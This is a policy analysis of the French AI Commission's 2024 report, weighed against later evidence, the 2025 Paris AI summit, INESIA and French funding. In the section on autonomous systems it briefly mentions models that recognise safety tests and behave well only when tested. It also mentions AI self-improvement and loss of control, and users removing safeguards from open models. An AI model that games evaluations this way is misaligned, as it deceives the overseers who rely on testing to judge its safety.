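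These answers about fakes were sensible, but no parliamentarian asked about a more important remark. Aghion said that AI "can improve itself", which he gave as a reason to expect faster research. Many AI safety researchers see self-improvement as one of the likelier ways for humans to lose control of AI, because its abilities could then grow faster than anyone can test them. Self-improvement is also hard to reconcile with the commission's forecast of gradual progress. Senator Pascale Gruny did ask how town halls, which often suffer cyberattacks, could protect themselves, but neither co-chair answered.

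### Biological weapons and open models

The commission wrote that generative AI did not appear to make physical, chemical or biological weapons easier to produce than an online search did. It cited a January 2024 study by Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The researchers asked teams playing attackers to plan a large biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had a language model. Experts scored the plans and found no statistically significant difference between the two groups' scores.

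That was useful evidence about the models of 2023, but the commission went beyond it, using a study of planning biological attacks to draw a conclusion about producing several kinds of weapons. With so few teams, the study could also have missed a moderate effect. The researchers noted that they had not measured how far the models were from being useful to an attacker.

The claim soon came into doubt. GovAI (2025), a research centre on AI governance, noted that by early 2025 more than one leading company had warned that its next systems could plausibly help with biological attacks. Later that year, several developers released models with added safeguards as a precaution because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, according to AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of the experts' findings. Anthropic did so in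 May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI in July with ChatGPT agent.

The developers said they could not rule out that their models would help a novice carry out an attack, which is weaker than showing that the models do help. A novice would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, and the experts found it hard to judge how much these barriers hold people back. But the developers did not declare their models harmless, even though they had commercial reasons to do so. The commission's comparison with a search engine has therefore failed as a guide to policy, though the models' effect on real attacks remains untested.

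The commission found no evidence that open models posed more biological or cyber risk than closed ones. It accepted that open models cut the cost of producing disinformation by 70% and made it easier to create sexual images of people without their consent. But models that could do this were already widely available online, so it concluded that restricting new ones would not reduce the risk. It added that people could also get around the safeguards on closed models.

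This was a fair argument for the models of early 2024, but it depends on new models adding no dangerous ability that the old ones lacked. If a model can help with a biological weapon, a developer that has kept the weights private can monitor its use, block accounts and tighten the filters. Once the weights are public, users can remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. So the claim about open models became doubtful along with the claim about biology. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Fattahi, 2026), another summary of the experts' work, adds that 23% of the best-performing specialised AI tools for biology could be open to misuse. The RAND study tested general language models, not these specialised tools.

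### Cyberattacks

The commission also saw nothing to suggest that AI would permanently change the balance between cybercriminals and defenders, provided the defenders adopted AI. This condition makes the claim very hard to refute, because if attackers gain an advantage, one can always blame defenders for adopting AI too slowly.

So far the evidence is mixed. Fattahi reports that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, have reached the top 5% in some cybersecurity competitions. The overall balance between attack and defence remains uncertain, according to AI Governance Tracker. This does not refute the commission's claim, but the condition attached to it is demanding, because the small towns that Gruny asked about often cannot buy AI tools and hire people to run them, as a large bank can.

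### Systems that act on their own

The commission's forecast that AI would improve at reasoning and mathematics has held up well. AI systems have since reached gold-medal level in mathematics, and the international experts reported rapid gains in coding and autonomous operation.

The report's forecast of gradual progress is harder to judge. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI can do, found that the length of tasks models could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and had reached about an hour. METR measured length by how long the tasks, which were mostly software tasks, take skilled humans.

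A steady doubling is gradual, with no sudden leap, but the length still more than triples in a year. Governments that wait for clear signs of danger before they start hiring specialists and writing rules would have little time to finish.

The commission imagined assistants that would take over tedious work, but gave much less thought to what happens when they act without supervision. The Jacques Delors Institute (2026), a think tank on European affairs, calls the arrival of systems that plan, use tools and correct themselves "a major paradigm shift". Such agents are riskier than chatbots because people have less chance to step in before a mistake does harm. Developers have made failures less common, but not rare enough for high-stakes work, according to AI Governance Tracker.

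According to heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the international experts still consider loss of control a risk but are unsure how large it is. The concern was always about systems more powerful than those of 2024, so two years without a catastrophe cannot settle the question.

The commission's main safeguard against such systems was testing. That was a good choice, and it has held up better than the €15 million budget the commission set aside for it. But testing has become harder because, according to Fattahi, some models have learned to tell a safety test from real use. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test can pass an evaluation and still be dangerous in use.

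## What the Paris summit and French policy since took from the report (2024 to 2026)

By the time the commission finished its work, France had already agreed to host the next international AI summit, and the members wrote several pages on how the government should use it. The agenda of the Paris summit in February 2025 followed those pages closely, but the results did not. One large proposal was adopted in a smaller form, and the most ambitious one was not taken up.

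### What the commission wanted from the summit

The French Artificial Intelligence Commission counted at least fifty international initiatives on AI. It thought none amounted to real governance, because they produced analysis and non-binding declarations. It wanted France to use the summit to found a World AI Organization by treaty with a coalition of like-minded countries, and to offer to host it.

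States and intergovernmental bodies would hold half the seats, and individuals from research, companies, private bodies serving the general interest, and local territories would hold the other half. The organisation would set binding standards for AI systems and for auditing them, assess the state of the science, and choose projects of worldwide benefit. The commission rejected a purely intergovernmental body because large private companies make much of the progress in AI. It also rejected the air transport model, in which airlines have one association and states another, because a few AI companies would have too much influence in the companies' association.

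This sat oddly with the government's recent opposition to binding rules on foundation models in the AI Act.

The commission proposed an International Fund for Public Interest AI that would spend about €500 million a year on open AI services, independent research and innovation in fields such as health. It kept the fund separate so that the body setting standards would not also hand out grants. Other donors would have had to pay for most of it, since the commission budgeted only €300 million over five years for all its diplomacy, or 12% of what the fund alone would need over that period.

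The commission also named four themes for the summit. The first was AI for the common good, including a "1% AI" scheme under which large investors in computing power would give 1% of that power to developing countries. The others were open innovation, the future of work, and safe and secure systems. On safety, it wanted countries to move toward common ways of evaluating AI.

### How the agenda took shape

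Bouverot was still finishing the report when one of Macron's aides phoned to offer her the job of special envoy. In March 2024, the month the report came out, Macron put her in charge of organising the summit, according to AFNU (2025), the French United Nations association. From that summer, five working groups prepared the summit's tracks on public-interest AI, work, innovation and culture, trusted AI, and global governance. The first four tracks correspond to the commission's four themes and the fifth to its World AI Organization, which is the best evidence for calling the report a blueprint.

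The organisers themselves claimed less influence for the report. In the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, Bouverot mentions the commission only as a recent step in French thinking that began in 2018, and Macron's editorial does not mention it. Bouverot had gone further in July 2024, telling the Washington AI Network (2024) podcast that France had volunteered to host the summit because of both the report and the Bletchley Park summit. The published report refers to the summit as already planned, so it cannot have been the reason, though the commission's discussions may have played a part. Her later account in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 31* (2025), that Macron decided to hold the summit after the one at Bletchley Park, fits the dates better.

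Pouget (2024), in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, calls the report influential but also traces France's position to Macron's earlier aims. Macron had promoted openness in AI since at least 2018, and had long wanted Europe to find a path separate from the United States and China. South Korea had also moved away from safety before France did, dropping the word from the name of its May 2024 summit and adding innovation and inclusion to the programme.

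Parliament had less influence on the agenda. Sabatou and colleagues addressed five of their 18 recommendations to the summit, but published them in late 2024, months after the working groups had started meeting. The Commission's report came early enough to shape the agenda, and its co-chair was running the preparations. The report probably gave the organisers a structure and some ready-made projects, though Macron had already set the overall direction.

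### What the summit delivered

| The commission's proposal | Outcome in February 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| World AI Organization | A map of governance needs and a statement by two officials | Dropped |
| Fund of €500 million a year | A foundation with the same target but far less money at its launch | Altered |
| 1% of computing power for developing countries | No such commitment among the main outcomes | Dropped |
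| Open innovation and shared data | Support for open models and public datasets | Adopted |
| International study of AI and work | A planned network of observatories and a voluntary pledge | Altered |
| Common methods for evaluating AI | No new standards | Dropped |

The proposal for a fund fared best. Five days before the summit, Bruno Fuchs, chair of the foreign affairs committee of the Assemblée nationale, put the budget of a planned public-interest foundation at €2.5 billion over five years, which matches the €500 million a year the commission had suggested. The foundation, Current AI, started with about $400 million, less than one year of that budget. Its chair is Martin Tisné, a member of the commission, which may help explain why this proposal outlasted the others.

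The World AI Organization the commission proposed became a working group. Singh and Verdier describe seven months of meetings between 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*. Companies and civil society groups had a third of the places, less than the half the commission had wanted for non-state members. The group did useful work in looking for points of consensus and identifying what AI governance needed, but this was far from a treaty.

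The working group must have started around July 2024. If its task was always to map the field, the organisers had given up on a treaty before the American election. In that case, Donald Trump's return to office three weeks before the summit was not the reason, even though binding standards would have achieved little without the United States, where most of the leading developers are.

The summit's declaration was also voluntary. In the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), the signatories back open models, a more diverse AI industry and a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) puts the initial number of signatories at 58 countries, including China and India. More joined, and Climate Action later counted 61 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission.

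The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit declaration. Reuters reported that Washington gave no immediate reason. A spokesperson for the British prime minister said Britain would only sign what was in its national interest, and the British government later said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. US Vice President JD Vance had warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. If his speech reflects Washington's reason for not signing, the two governments had nearly opposite objections, and a small change in wording would not have satisfied both.

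Two of the summit's main results were not among the commission's recommendations. One was a coalition for sustainable AI, which France set up with two UN agencies. It had about a hundred participants and the support of some twenty countries and international organisations, according to *La stratégie nationale pour l’intelligence artificielle* (2025), a review by the Cour des comptes, France's national audit office. The commission had wanted more transparency about AI's environmental impact, but as a national policy.

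The other was €109 billion of private investment in France, mostly for data centres. This fits the commission's plan to leave most data centres to private companies. The government also put a faster procedure for large data centres into a bill. The sum is about four times the commission's whole budget, but it is promised over several years. A data centre in France also doesn't make the country much less dependent if a foreign investor owns it and foreign companies rent the chips.

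### From "safety" to "action"

The loudest criticism was that the organisers had left out discussion of risk. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes such discussions as "not so much deprioritised as excised". Participants had to arrange their own sessions on security threats in hotels around Paris. The International AI Safety Report, which scientists had finished less than two weeks earlier, was given a back room. According to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, banners in the main hall promoted "AI Science, not Science Fiction". Companies had promised at the Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks in time for Paris, but the programme had no session to check whether they had.

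Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* blames Bouverot for setting the tone by dismissing existential risk as science fiction, and points to Mistral's ties with the government. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called the summit a missed opportunity. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute had been more hopeful beforehand, praising France as a champion of international cooperation and urging it to take the lead, according to an AFP report in The News International.

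Bouverot told AFP that the organisers did not want to talk "only about the risks", because AI also offered real opportunities. Before the summit, she had also said that there was no current evidence that AI could escape human control, and that companies had already made many safety commitments. But three days after the summit, Bouverot (2025) listed loss of control among the worries about AI, along with concentrations of power and the effects on jobs and the environment.

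Others were glad that the word "safety" was dropped. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that politicians had adopted it because fears of human extinction embarrassed them but they were afraid to dismiss those fears completely. The argument has some merit, since "safety" had come to cover risks ranging from biased software to human extinction. A broader agenda was also easier to defend to countries that mainly worried about being left out of AI.

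The organisers could have done all this without putting the scientists in a side room. They had a new scientific assessment ready to present, of the kind the commission had wanted from its World AI Organization. The commission had also wanted progress on evaluation. The summit therefore did less on safety than the commission had proposed, even though the commission had been dismissive of extinction risk. In her remark about evidence, Bouverot judged the danger by current systems, which is also a weakness of the report.

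### A safety institute without a new institution

France did more at home, where the government created INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security, in early 2025. It brings together the state's cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory and a government unit that analyses digital platforms. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry's enterprise directorate run it jointly.

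INESIA fits the commission's preference for shared testing capacity over a single office, because it pools existing experts and has no legal structure of its own. But France was also influenced by Britain and other countries, which had been setting up safety institutes since Bletchley, and it needed a counterpart in their international network.

The government planned to spend €36 million on evaluation and security, more than twice the commission's figure of €15 million. The Cour des comptes found that by the end of June 2025 the government had committed none of this money and had not yet chosen an agency to manage it, even though the work has to keep up with new models.

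### How much of the plan France funded

The interministerial committee on AI met on 6 February 2025, just before the summit, and launched a third phase of the national strategy. The French government's *Comité interministériel de l’Intelligence artificielle* (2025) put total investment since 2018 at more than €2.5 billion. The commission had asked for about twice that amount each year.

The Cour des comptes published its assessment that November. The state had planned to spend €1.1 billion on the strategy's second phase, from 2023 to 2025, a third less than it first announced. By mid-2025 it had spent only 35% of the money. The auditors attributed the changes of plan to tighter public finances and the need to move money to generative AI. They attributed the low spending to the slow start of most programmes.

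The planned amount is about €370 million a year, roughly 7% of what the commission proposed. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the commission's total included health care, schools and semiconductors, which the state also funds from other budgets. Still, the auditors' findings on individual areas suggest that most of the large recommendations received far less money than proposed.

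Semiconductors were the commission's most expensive item, at €7.7 billion. The national AI strategy had €66 million for components that run AI inside devices and €50 million for a European microelectronics project. France also funds chips through a separate electronics strategy. But the auditors asked the government for a "realistic ambition" in this field, which suggests they did not expect spending on the commission's scale.

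The commission wanted €5.5 billion for public services, where the auditors called the results very disappointing. State inspectors found a similar problem a few months later. Garcia-Gonzalez, El Issami and colleagues (2026) estimated that up to 40% of public employees might be using AI on their own initiative, without any rules, which suggests that many want tools their employer has not provided.

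Support for companies adopting AI was also modest, and the expected acceleration had not happened. The government responded in 2025 with the *Osez l'IA* ("Dare AI") plan, which sends "AI ambassadors" to help businesses that do not know where to start. The state bank BPI promised to invest up to €10 billion in AI by 2029. The commission had proposed a "France & AI" fund of the same size, but wanted large companies to provide most of the money.

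The strategy did better in research and start-ups. France rose from 13th to 5th place in the Global AI Index, an international ranking, and had more than 1,000 AI start-ups, which raised nearly €2 billion in 2024. The Cour des comptes also credited the government with expanding public computing power and holding a successful summit in Paris. Most of these were priorities before the commission met. The government was slowest to act on the commission's calls to reach beyond specialists to workers, small companies and public offices.

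The auditors' ten recommendations cover training, adoption by companies, access to data, chips and public services, much as the commission's had twenty months earlier. Recommendations in French AI reports have often gone unimplemented, and about a third of those Cédric Villani made in 2018 were still largely waiting for action in 2025. In 2026, *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, a written question from the deputy Valentin to the AI minister, contrasted the government's €109 billion announcement with the auditors' findings.

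### The French position in 2026

Bouverot is still Macron's special envoy for AI, according to Tokyo Forum's speaker profile, *Anne Bouverot*. In February 2026 she spoke at the next summit in the series, in India, where she said AI was "not a privilege of a few nations". She also described fierce competition around AI and "coalitions of the willing" that include France, India and Brazil, according to Digital Watch's summary of her speech, *Building Trusted AI at Scale*. The idea is close to the commission's coalition of like-minded countries, but it doesn't include the treaty.

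Protecting children has become a larger part of the French message. Macron promised at the India summit to use France's 2026 presidency of the G7 to protect them from digital abuse. Bouverot warned in Context's *Q&A* that AI could quickly worsen the harm social media does to young people, including to their self-esteem. She had also warned parliament about social networks in 2024. The focus on children keeps French diplomacy on harms that people can already see.

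Aghion still expects AI to raise productivity growth by about as much as the commission estimated, but he now attributes less of the gain to automation. 陈 (2026), in *诺奖得主阿吉翁：AI有望使生产率增速每年提高1.08个百分点*, reported his speech to a Shanghai conference in September 2026. Aghion kept the 0.68 percentage points a year for automation from his 2024 reply to Acemoglu and added at least 0.4 for AI's help in producing new ideas, a contribution that is harder to measure. The total of 1.08 falls within the commission's range, which covered automation alone.

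He still regards weak competition as the main threat to these gains, and told the conference that the markets supplying AI companies were already highly concentrated. He also wanted schools to keep some learning free of AI and to tell pupils about its risks. In November the government made him an honorary member of the Conseil d'analyse économique (CAE), which advises it on economic policy.

That month Aghion said in Brussels that AI was speeding up both the loss and the creation of jobs, according to BriefTea's *Nobel economist Aghion says AI can grow Europe's economy*. He praised Denmark, where employers can dismiss people easily but the state gives the unemployed strong support. The Danish system would be expensive for France to copy. The commission had proposed little money for continuing training, and the auditors found that France was still behind in adapting its courses to AI.
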